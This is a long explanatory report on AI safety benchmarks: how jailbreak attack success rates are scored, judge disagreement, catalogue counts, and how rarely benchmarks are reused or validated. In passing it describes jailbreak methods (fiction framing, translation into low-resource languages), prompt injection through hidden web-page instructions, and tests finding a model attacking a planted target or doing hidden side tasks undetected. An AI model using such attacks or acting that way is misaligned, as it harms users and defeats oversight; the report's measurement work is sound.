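# Why AI safety benchmarks multiply faster than they are reused or validated

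## What is an AI safety benchmark, and what counts as reusing or validating one?

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts, with a scoring rule, that researchers publish so that others can compare AI models on some kind of harm or unsafe behaviour. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of open datasets for language model safety, covers tests of social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, flattery of the user and power-seeking, and notes that safety has no single agreed definition. The five benchmarks in *HELM Safety*, a suite that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled at Stanford University, range in size from 100 prompts that almost anyone would call harmful to 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias.

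The benchmark format is older than the concern with AI safety. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded many ambitious promises about machine intelligence and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. DARPA set a concrete problem, gave entrants shared data, and scored them all on further data that none of them had seen. The format depends on many people taking the same test, because a benchmark that only its makers run ranks only the few models they tried at the time.

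Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Whether anyone runs these benchmarks again after their release is a separate question from whether their scores measure what their names suggest.

### From a list of requests to a score

A very small hypothetical benchmark might contain 20 requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords). Its makers wrap each request in a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's training to refuse, for example by asking for the email as a scene in a novel. The model answers each prompt once. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether each answer counts as safe. Mu (2026) observes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that the judge is increasingly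 software because studies now produce thousands of answers.

Suppose three judges, a keyword rule and two rubrics, label the 20 answers below. The keyword rule checks only for stock refusal phrases. The rubrics label each answer by how much help it gives, but they treat partial help differently.

| Answer (invented data) | Number | Keyword rule | Lenient rubric | Strict rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
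| Open refusal | 11 | safe | safe | safe |
| No refusal, but no help either | 4 | harmful | safe | safe |
| Vague or partial help | 2 | harmful | harmful | safe |
| Specific, usable help | 3 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| **Attack success rate** | 20 | 9/20 = 45% | 5/20 = 25% | 3/20 = 15% |

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw an answer the judge calls harmful. Here it is 45, 25 or 15 per cent depending on the judge, although the model, prompts and answers are the same. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, here 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. The two rates add up to 100 per cent only under the keyword rule, which counts any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack. A high refusal rate is not always good. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, mixes safe requests with unsafe ones to identify models that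 refuse too much.

The number of tries matters too. Let the model answer each of the 20 prompts five times, and count a request as a success if any of its five answers gives usable help. If four more requests give way on a later try, the strict rubric now yields 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent, although perhaps only 12 of the 100 answers were usable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition in this form:

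ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of requests, K is the number of tries allowed for each, and J is the judge's verdict on answer y to request q, with 1 meaning harmful. The result is a share of requests, and it cannot fall as K rises. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 60 per cent for 90 tries.

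Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a study by Huang and others that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for one jailbreak and 31 per cent for another. The first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one, so the two rates were not directly comparable.

Real judges can disagree more than those in the invented table. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, in which models have seen little text. It succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7 per cent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent according to a language model with a written rubric. It ranked first of the eight under two judges and last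 under the third. When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

Some of that gap comes from selection, since the classifier scored only one answer per request, chosen by a separate program. Rubrics are also not always stricter than classifiers. A jailbreak built on science-fiction stories scored zero with the classifier and 37.3 per cent with the rubric.

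When judges disagree, finding out which is wrong requires answers that people have labelled. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), who introduced the rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. Mu later tried six common judges on the same human-labelled answers. On a set of 330 answers with no open refusals, people agreed with only 64.7 per cent of the successes reported by a judge that gives one overall verdict. The best of the six, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the failed attempts as successful. Mu's ranking needs some caution, because each of the two labelled datasets came from a team that had also built one of the judges.

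A judge with a steady error would at least leave the order of models intact. The trouble is that errors need not be steady. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems are equally unsafe, with half of their answers truly harmful, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. Suppose that on system A it catches 76 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones, while on system B the figures are 90 and 30. The measured rates are then:

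- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

System B looks much worse solely because of the judge. Even a change in style can cause such errors. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as storytelling, and several software judges then let more unsafe answers through, although the human labels stayed the same. Reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found language models fairly reliable at spotting violent content but unreliable on bad financial advice.

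### Why the score is harder to read than one in arithmetic

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to solve word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the correct one. People may disagree about whether this measures reasoning, but they can agree on the correct answers. Harmlessness is harder to score because somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and reasonable people disagree about that.

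Yu and colleagues distinguish tests of ability, which describe what a model can do, from safety tests, which involve a value judgement about it. A more capable model may deserve a worse safety score than its predecessor because it can give real help with a weapon and the predecessor could not. The knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful to someone with bad intentions, so the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next, which a list of prompts does not show.

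Choosing a benchmark's prompts involves a judgement about harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such prompts gets a bad safety score for behaviour that many people would want.

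Another weakness of refusal rates is that they give every kind of request the same weight. Yu and colleagues estimated how often a model answers each kind by multiplying the share of those requests it answered by their frequency in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8 per cent) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1 per cent), but it would answer an estimated 10 or so self-harm requests per million queries, compared with about 70 hateful or toxic ones. These estimates do not account for how bad each answer was or whether anyone acted on it.

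### Four things that people call reuse

A later paper may simply **cite** a benchmark, which someone can do without ever opening its files. Most counts of reuse still rely on citations for lack of a better measure. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used them as a stand-in for adoption because no central record exists of which benchmarks people actually run.

**Running** an existing benchmark in later work is a different matter. Nguyen and colleagues did this with AdvBench three years after its release, but they ran 50 of its requests, which an earlier team had selected to remove near-duplicates, so the benchmark's name alone can mislead. Chu and colleagues point out that when the original code no longer works, each team repairs it in its own way, so two papers that report results on the same benchmark may have run somewhat different tests.

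Developers also **report** benchmark scores when they release a model. The release announcement, a post or press release, gives a few selected scores, while the longer system card describes the model's tests, including safety tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted benchmarks in announcements but excluded system cards, though they acknowledged that system cards are important for safety. A safety benchmark could therefore be in regular use but missing from their count.

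Finally, researchers **copy** items from an old benchmark into a new one. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. They read this change as a sign that the field is maturing. They may be right, but copying also adds to the number of benchmarks. The new benchmark has its own name and scores, and researchers can produce those scores without running the old one.

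A benchmark is reused, in the strict sense, only when someone runs it, whether for a paper or for a model's release. Running the same benchmark on different models makes their scores comparable.

### Validation, and why working code is not enough

Validating a benchmark means gathering evidence that its score supports the claim someone makes from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a four-step procedure for this from psychological and educational testing. To illustrate it with the invented benchmark, suppose a developer's old model had an attack success rate of 30 per cent and its new one has a rate of 15 per cent.

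1. The developer states the claim, for instance that the new model gives less usable help to fraudsters.
2. It lists what has to be true for the claim to follow. The 20 requests must resemble what fraudsters ask for, both models must have had the same number of tries, and the judge must not err more often on one model than on the other.
3. It looks for evidence on each point, for and against. People might label a sample of answers from both models, or compare the requests with real cases of fraud.
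4. It cuts the claim down to what the evidence will bear. Perhaps all that survives is that the new model gives less help with these phishing requests when they come dressed up as fiction.

Checking that the code runs is a separate matter. Chu and colleagues did this for a group of safety benchmarks, allowing up to four hours of setup and repairs for each. The check is useful because nobody can reuse a test that will not start. But a keyword judge can run without errors and still count four useless answers as harmful.

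Much of validation concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality in its name, such as harmlessness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Researchers therefore check validity indirectly, by comparing the test's scores with scores from other tests. The scores should agree with those from tests of the same quality and differ from those from tests of other qualities.

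A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum and it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the best models have similar scores well below the maximum and a later advance may separate them again. On a valid test, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Baack and colleagues note that the most popular benchmarks keep one public set of items that never changes. Contamination undermines the score because a test supports conclusions about new cases only if the model has not already learned from the test. A model that has trained on the 20 phishing prompts may refuse all of them and still help with a new one.

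## How many safety benchmarks exist, and is the number still rising?

No official register of AI safety benchmarks exists, so counts vary. Solanke (2026) lists 195 in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210, and Röttger and colleagues found 144 open datasets up to December 2024. Two other searches covered only benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, while *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports 80.

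The number of safety benchmarks is still rising, but researchers disagree about whether new releases are slowing. Röttger and colleagues report that 2024 was the busiest year so far, while Solanke reports that releases peaked in 2023 and have fallen since.

### What each count includes

| Compiled by | Entries | Search | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 datasets, June 2018 to December 2024 | Public appeal for suggestions, then the reference lists of known papers | Open text datasets on language model safety, including some for training |
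| Solanke | 195 benchmarks, 2018 to 2026 | No description | Broad, with some agent tests and some tests of factual accuracy and finance |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 benchmarks | Keywords, in six conference and library sources and a preprint server | Anything meant to reduce harm from AI, including fairness and privacy tests |
| Li and colleagues | 40 benchmarks, April 2023 to March 2026 | Keywords, citation tracing and conference proceedings | Agents that use tools or act in an environment, with no chat-only tests |
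| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* | 80 benchmarks | Manual check of 413 papers | Agents that call tools, with no extensions that only add data or metrics |

The agreement between the two largest totals is a coincidence. Yu and colleagues read benchmarks in batches until further batches stopped revealing new methods or new kinds of risk, which happened after about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. They weren't trying to find every benchmark, and might well have stopped at a similar point in a field of 300 or 1,000. Their total of 210 is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show whether the number is still rising.

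Röttger and colleagues put a first list of datasets online in January 2024, asked for additions on Twitter and Reddit, and then followed up references. They decided against a keyword search because it returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets that never use the word "safety". Their rules exclude images, audio and code generation, as well as tests of factual accuracy that don't bear directly on safety.

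The review counts datasets, which vary widely in size. One paper, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, accounts for six entries, one of which has 40 prompts. HackAPrompt, which contains 601,757 prompts from a public hacking competition, is a single entry. Of the first 102 datasets in the review, 80 were for evaluation only, so some entries are not benchmarks in the strict sense.

Solanke worked alone and recorded each benchmark in detail, including the formula behind each metric. The catalogue's weakness is its selection, which includes a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA and a test that compares AI tools on financial analysis. A stricter definition of safety would give a lower total.

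The two agent counts give some idea of how much a careful search can miss. Li and colleagues searched four databases and conference proceedings and found half as many benchmarks as the other team, who published at about the same time. This may be partly because Li's team required published data, code or detailed methods. But they also accepted agents that act in an environment without calling tools, which should have made their list longer.

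*A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, on Röttger's website (2025), listed 149 text datasets by April 2025. These overlap very little with the 80 agent benchmarks, so together they make well over 200. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because this total excludes tests that use images or audio and text datasets released since.

### Did releases peak in 2023 or in 2024?

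Solanke reports 57 benchmarks in 2023, a rise of 307 per cent from the previous year, followed by a fall of 18 per cent in 2024. These percentages imply about 14 benchmarks in 2022 and 47 in 2024. The table lists these counts alongside figures for three successive editions of SafetyPrompts, the catalogue that Röttger and colleagues maintain. The figures for April 2025 come from a tally of the dated entries on the site.

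| Year of release | SafetyPrompts, March 2024 | SafetyPrompts, December 2024 | SafetyPrompts, April 2025 | Solanke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | 9 | 9 | 9 | – |
| 2021 | 15 | 16 | 16 | – |
| 2022 | 16 | 17 | 17 | about 14 |
| 2023 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 57 |
| 2024 | 15 (two months) | 59 | 63 | about 47 |
| 2025 | – | – | 3 (to April) | a steeper fall |
| **Total** | **102** | **144** | **149** | **195** |

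Both catalogues show a surge in 2023. Röttger and colleagues link it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Solanke links it to the release of GPT-4 a few months later. The catalogues differ on what happened after the surge.

The difference in scope between the catalogues should have the opposite effect. Solanke's broader catalogue includes agent tests, which hardly existed before 2024, so it should show the stronger growth that year.

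SafetyPrompts' count of datasets from 2023 fell from 47 to 43 and then to 41, even though the catalogue grew by almost half. The count fell because Röttger and colleagues record the date of each publication's most recent version, so a dataset released with a preprint in 2023 moves to 2024 if a conference publishes the paper that year. XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, was public in August 2023, but the catalogue dates it to June 2024.

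At least eight of the 63 datasets that the site assigns to 2024 were already public in 2023, including SimpleSafetyTests, DecodingTrust and GPTFuzzer. Moving those eight to 2023 lowers the 2024 count to 55 and raises the 2023 count from 41 to 49. Moving four more would put 2023 ahead, and at least four more probably exist, since papers in this field commonly circulate for months before a conference publishes them.

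Solanke's references date two of the eight, HEx-PHI and RuLES, to 2023, which fits a catalogue that dates benchmarks by first release. But they date XSTest to 2024, so that catalogue may not follow the rule consistently either. The record high in SafetyPrompts for 2024 and the 18 per cent fall in the other count are both weak evidence of whether researchers were producing more or fewer benchmarks than in 2023. Both counts show more than three times as many new releases in 2024 as in 2022.

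### Is the field consolidating?

Solanke interprets the decline after 2023 as a shift "from benchmark expansion to benchmark consolidation", in which researchers curate and refine the tests they have. The drop in 2025 is the main support for this, but there are reasons to doubt it.

An earlier audit for the same project, in November 2025, covered 176 benchmarks, and the catalogue gained 19 over the following months. At least ten of its entries date from January to March 2026, so if Solanke removed nothing in the meantime, at most nine of the additions can be from 2025 or earlier. Benchmarks from the last weeks of 2025 had little time to be included.

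Those ten entries are also evidence against a slowdown. Ten in three months is a rate of 40 a year, not far below the roughly 47 in 2024. But ten is a small number, and someone compiling a catalogue in early 2026 would naturally notice new releases, so this is far from enough to show a new rise.

Another reason is that much of the activity had moved to agents. Li and colleagues found two agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and the sharpest growth in 2025, the year Solanke's count falls most. A fall of more than 18 per cent puts Solanke's 2025 figure at 38 or lower, so at least 19 benchmarks would have to be missing for 2025 to match 2023. One count includes 80 agent benchmarks and another only 40, so an omission of that size is quite possible. It is not certain, because Solanke includes some agent tests but gives no separate figure for them.

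Fewer releases would amount to consolidation only if researchers were also settling on shared tests and shared ways of scoring them. Solanke's main complaint is that the field is fragmented, and the paper's evidence supports this. Only seven of the 195 benchmarks reach the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which requires community-standard status or a strong citation record. Three benchmarks report a "safety score", but each defines it differently. In one it means that the model leaked no forbidden information, in another it is an equally weighted measure of safety for individual students, and in the third it is a weighted measure of medical safety.

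Röttger and colleagues expected 2025 to set another record. The three datasets from 2025 on Röttger's site don't show whether it did, because the list stops in early April and he adds entries when he comes across them or someone suggests them. Solanke's figures suggest that the forecast was wrong for the text datasets they had in mind, but the evidence is not conclusive because the catalogue has gaps. The number of agent benchmarks does seem to have grown exceptionally fast in 2025.

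### What the benchmarks cover

SafetyPrompts sorts datasets by purpose. "Broad safety" means that a dataset covers several kinds of unsafe behaviour, and "narrow safety" that it covers one, such as flattery or leaking private information. "Value alignment" covers moral judgement and opinions. This is how the 149 entries on the site divide up, using its own dates:

| Purpose | To 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Total |
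|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 14 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 35 |
| Value alignment | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Broad safety | 4 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 1 | 55 |
| Narrow safety | 0 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 26 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

More than half of the datasets up to 2021 are about social bias, compared with about one in eight of those from 2024. The early bias datasets were mostly about gender. Two from 2018, WinoBias and WinoGender, tested whether a system relied on stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun refers to. Companies did much to establish broad safety as a subject in 2022, when Anthropic published large collections of attempts to provoke its models into harmful answers and Meta published general safety tests for chatbots.

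Adversarial tests fall into several of these categories. JailbreakBench is classed as broad safety, two datasets on hijacking a model's instructions as narrow safety, and HackAPrompt as "other". The agent benchmarks are largely adversarial too, though the attack often doesn't come from the user. In 13 of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Nine cover interactions between several agents, and only six test for tendencies in the agent itself, such as scheming or resisting shutdown.

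Building a dataset has also become easier. HolisticBias, from 2022, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,758 test cases. By 2023 researchers could have a language model write every prompt, and in the first edition of their review Röttger and colleagues found that 12 of that year's 47 datasets were made this way. One team had GPT-3.5 generate its 200 harmful questions. This ease removes one reason to reuse an old dataset, though it doesn't explain why researchers want a new one.

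Most safety datasets are still only in English. In the first edition of SafetyPrompts, 88 of 102 datasets (86 per cent) were English-only, and the whole collection covered just 19 languages. Solanke found almost the same share, 165 of 195 (85 per cent). Newer datasets include tests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Röttger and colleagues regard the lack of non-English datasets as the most obvious gap in the field, both because billions of people use other languages and because ideas of what is safe differ between cultures.

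### Growth in benchmarks and growth in use

A catalogue records that a benchmark was published, but not how often it has been run. Its counts can still show how much use would have had to grow to keep up with publication. SafetyPrompts lists 42 datasets published through 2022 and 144 published by the end of 2024. For the average dataset to be run as often each year as before, the total number of runs per year would have had to grow to about 3.4 times its earlier level between 2022 and 2024.

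That may have happened, because the number of models to test was also growing quickly. Even then, the average could be made up of a few datasets that nearly everyone runs and a hundred that hardly anyone does. A fall in releases would be just as hard to interpret, because researchers might be reusing existing tests, or they might have lost interest in the subject and be running fewer tests overall.

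## How often is a safety benchmark used again after its release?

A few safety benchmarks stay in use for years, but most of them are rarely mentioned in the documents companies release with new models. BBQ, a test of social bias from 2021, still has its own section in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But at least 109 of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts appeared neither in the release documents of the leading models of mid-2024 nor in nine popular test suites. Academic use may be higher, but nobody has counted it well.

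### What developers reported in 2024

Röttger and colleagues took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, as of 25 July 2024. Those entries came from 29 model releases, all by companies. For each release, the team looked for safety results in the technical report, blog post or model card (a document that describes a model and its tests).

Developers gave at least one measured safety result in 16 of the 29 releases. Five of these used only open datasets, eight used both open datasets and private tests, and three (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used only private tests. The other 13 releases, which included the leaderboard's strongest model, GPT-4o, had no safety results.

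Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ in six. No other dataset appeared in more than three. Developers must therefore have reported between 35 and 38 results on these datasets, 14 of them on TruthfulQA or BBQ. Seven of the results came from one release, Google's Gemma 2. TruthfulQA's lead is a little misleading, because developers often presented it as a test of ability rather than safety.

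An earlier version of the review found that 12 of 102 datasets were in use by March 2024, a figure that Kaiyom and colleagues cited as a reason for building HELM Safety. The catalogue later grew to 144 datasets, of which 14, or about 10 per cent, were in use. That share slightly understates reuse because the catalogue runs to December 2024, while the model releases stop in July. Measured against the 102 datasets already listed in March, 14 would be about 14 per cent. Both counts are now out of date because the models they cover are more than two years old.

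The five datasets that developers reused most all came out between 2020 and 2022, although more than two thirds of the catalogue was from 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test how a model continues a piece of text, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Röttger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to switch to newer datasets rather than keep reusing the same five.

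A benchmark can also stay in use as part of a suite, a collection of tests that are run together. The same team examined nine popular suites, six general and three devoted to safety. The suites included 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which were in only one suite. TruthfulQA was in four, and BBQ, RealToxicityPrompts, XSTest, ETHICS and DoNotAnswer were in three each.

At least five datasets appeared in both a suite and a model release, so the two lists together cover at most 35 of the 144. Some of the remaining 109 or more had only just come out. Others were never meant to become standard tests, since 32 datasets in the catalogue were not made purely for evaluation.

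### Which models had results on the same tests?

Even among well-known benchmarks, results were missing for most models. Before running the five tests in HELM Safety on 24 prominent models, Kaiyom and colleagues checked which results were already public. With 24 models and five tests, there were 120 results to look for. This is how they divide up by developer:

| Developer | Models | Result for this model | Result for an earlier version only | No result | Tests with a result for this model |
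|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | BBQ, XSTest, AnthropicRedTeam |
| OpenAI | 5 | 6 | 0 | 19 | BBQ, HarmBench, XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests |
| Cohere | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | SimpleSafetyTests |
| Meta | 5 | 0 | 4 | 21 | – |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | – |
| Google | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | – |
| Alibaba, Databricks and DeepSeek | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
| **Total** | **24** | **17** | **9** | **94** | |

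Of the 120 possible results for 24 models on five tests, only 17, or 14 per cent, were available for the exact model. Thirteen models had no result on any of the tests, even for an earlier version. AnthropicRedTeam, a collection of attacks that Anthropic published in 2022, had results only for Anthropic's own models.

Developers probably reported fewer results than the table shows, because Kaiyom's team accepted results from a benchmark's creators as well as from the company behind the model. Some of OpenAI's six results, for example, may come from the creators of HarmBench or XSTest. Results that creators publish when they release a benchmark are not reuse. The team then ran all five tests on all 24 models, producing about seven times as many results as it had found.

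### Announcements in 2025

Safety benchmarks may look neglected simply because most benchmarks are neglected. The best evidence on this comes from Baack and colleagues, who recorded every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the announcements, naming 231 in total.

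| Who highlighted the benchmark in 2025 | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, in one release | 89 | 38.5% |
| One developer, in several releases | 57 | 24.7% |
| Two to five developers | 68 | 29.4% |
| Six or more of the 11 developers | 17 | 7.4% |
| **Total** | **231** | **100%** |

In all, 146 benchmarks, or 63.2 per cent, were each used by only one developer. A few were much more popular. AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements, compared with only 24.5 per cent for the tenth most common benchmark.

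These figures describe tests of ability. According to Baack's team, none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety. That may be slightly too strong, because their classification puts two benchmarks from 2025 in a health category that covers safety as well as accuracy. Even counting those two, safety was almost absent from the announcements. Because the team left out system cards, this is better evidence of how companies advertise models than of whether they test them for safety.

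The study is still useful as a comparison. Companies have good reason to run popular ability tests, since buyers look at the scores, yet 38.5 per cent of the benchmarks in the study appeared in only one release. In the 2024 sample, the share was 43 per cent, or six of the 14 safety datasets in use. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, because a benchmark has more chances to appear again in 139 releases than in 29. But they give no reason to think that only safety has a long list of rarely used tests.

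The 2025 data cover a single year, which makes reuse look rarer than it is. Some benchmarks that appeared once may have become popular later, since 28.1 per cent came out during that year, and some older ones may have been popular before it. The data also leave out benchmarks that no developer highlighted in an announcement, which makes reuse look more common than it is.

### Who makes the benchmarks that developers use?

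Companies now write a large share of the tests on which they report. Baack and colleagues found that, across the 231 benchmarks, 43.9 per cent of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0 per cent an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3 per cent, and for those that Western developers highlighted it was 64.5 per cent. These are shares of authors, not benchmarks, so they are heavily influenced by papers with very long author lists, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of difficult academic questions with hundreds of authors.

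At least some of the reuse comes from companies running their own tests again. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them on their own models. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. A company is likely to use a benchmark it made, whereas a university team has to persuade somebody else to run its test.

A benchmark's use is also weak evidence of its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of the test in announcements came after that report. Developers clearly kept citing the test despite the criticism, though the figure doesn't show that interest grew, because about half the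 year remained when the report appeared.

Developers also do not always use a test for the same purpose. Only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a measure of programming. In others, developers offered the score as evidence of reasoning or of skill as an agent. A count of announcements does not distinguish between these uses.

### What is left in the system cards of 2026?

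System cards still include published safety benchmarks, but companies rely heavily on tests that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles harmful requests on the company's Production Benchmarks. These contain conversations based on difficult cases from real use, which OpenAI chose because its existing models did not yet respond ideally to them. They replaced an earlier in-house set on which the models already scored too well for it to be of much use.

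OpenAI also built its main fixed jailbreak test itself. It had attacker models write prompts that could get past older GPT models, and half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not helped generate training data. Using a separate attacker is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned more than a list of known attacks. But other developers cannot use the test to compare models, and OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

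Outside tests appear in more specialised areas. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. When an attacker had 15 tries at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

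Anthropic also uses its own standard set of tests for harmful requests and reports results on several published benchmarks. Besides BBQ, these include MASK, which tests honesty, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without being detected. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but these included both published and private tests, so the number of each can't be inferred from who ran them.

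In both system cards, the company tests for ordinary harmful requests largely with its own material. Such requests fall under broad safety, which is the largest group in SafetyPrompts but also the area where companies least need outside help, because they have far more real conversations to draw on than any university. By contrast, a test of virology or hacking takes expertise that a company may prefer to get from outside.

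Some benchmarks are used by more than one company. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on HealthBench, a public test of health answers that OpenAI created, and both use ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking ability. Anthropic uses ExploitGym as one of several measures of what its model can do. OpenAI also adapted it to test restraint, by taking some of the hardest problems and planting a second target in the software that runs the test, to see whether a model would attack that instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures measure how often a model attacked the planted target, so they are not ExploitGym scores in the usual sense.

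Smaller changes can matter too. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research groups SecureBio and CAIS, in its assessment of biological risk, and recently updated its version to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and given how small they are, it is probably right. Still, anyone who compared an old score with a new one under the same name could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better at virology.

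### Abandoned benchmarks and borrowed prompts

Sometimes a benchmark's own makers lose interest in it. *Abandoned?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, followed up three prominent Chinese safety benchmarks and found little activity after their launch. The organisation behind one of them, SuperCLUE-Safety, released it in September 2023 and posted nothing further about it, while updating its other benchmarks every week or so. The safety benchmark still saw some use, as a September 2024 article promoted the score of a model from the phone maker OPPO. Three cases are too few to support a general rate, but this one is informative because the organisation was clearly able to maintain a benchmark.

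A benchmark's prompts can stay in use after interest in the benchmark fades. Röttger and colleagues found 34 datasets from 2024 that contained older material. Ten took all of their items from earlier datasets, and the other 24 took some. QHarm, one of the ten, came entirely from a collection that Anthropic published in 2022. Other researchers put existing prompts into new templates or had a language model expand them.

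The share of datasets that borrowed items rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in 2024, but part of that rise may be because the catalogue dates some 2023 datasets too late. If eight to twelve datasets are in the wrong year, and they borrowed as often as the rest of the 2024 group, the true share for 2023 would be about 30 per cent. The increase would still be large. It would shrink to a few percentage points only if twelve were misdated and all twelve had borrowed items, which is unlikely.

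Newer benchmarks reuse prompts from older ones, so old prompts are run on more models than the use of their original benchmarks suggests. There are also fewer new tests than datasets in the catalogue, because about one in six of the 2024 datasets consisted entirely of older items.

### How much reuse would be enough?

There is no agreed rate of reuse for a healthy field. Solanke rates seven of 195 benchmarks "Popular", but the label doesn't measure use, so it doesn't show that under 4 per cent are reused. "Popular" is a level on a complexity scale alongside High, Medium and Low, yet benchmarks are placed there for their reputation or citations, regardless of complexity. A benchmark that many researchers run but few cite might not qualify. Solanke sets no numerical threshold for reputation or citations and does not name the seven benchmarks.

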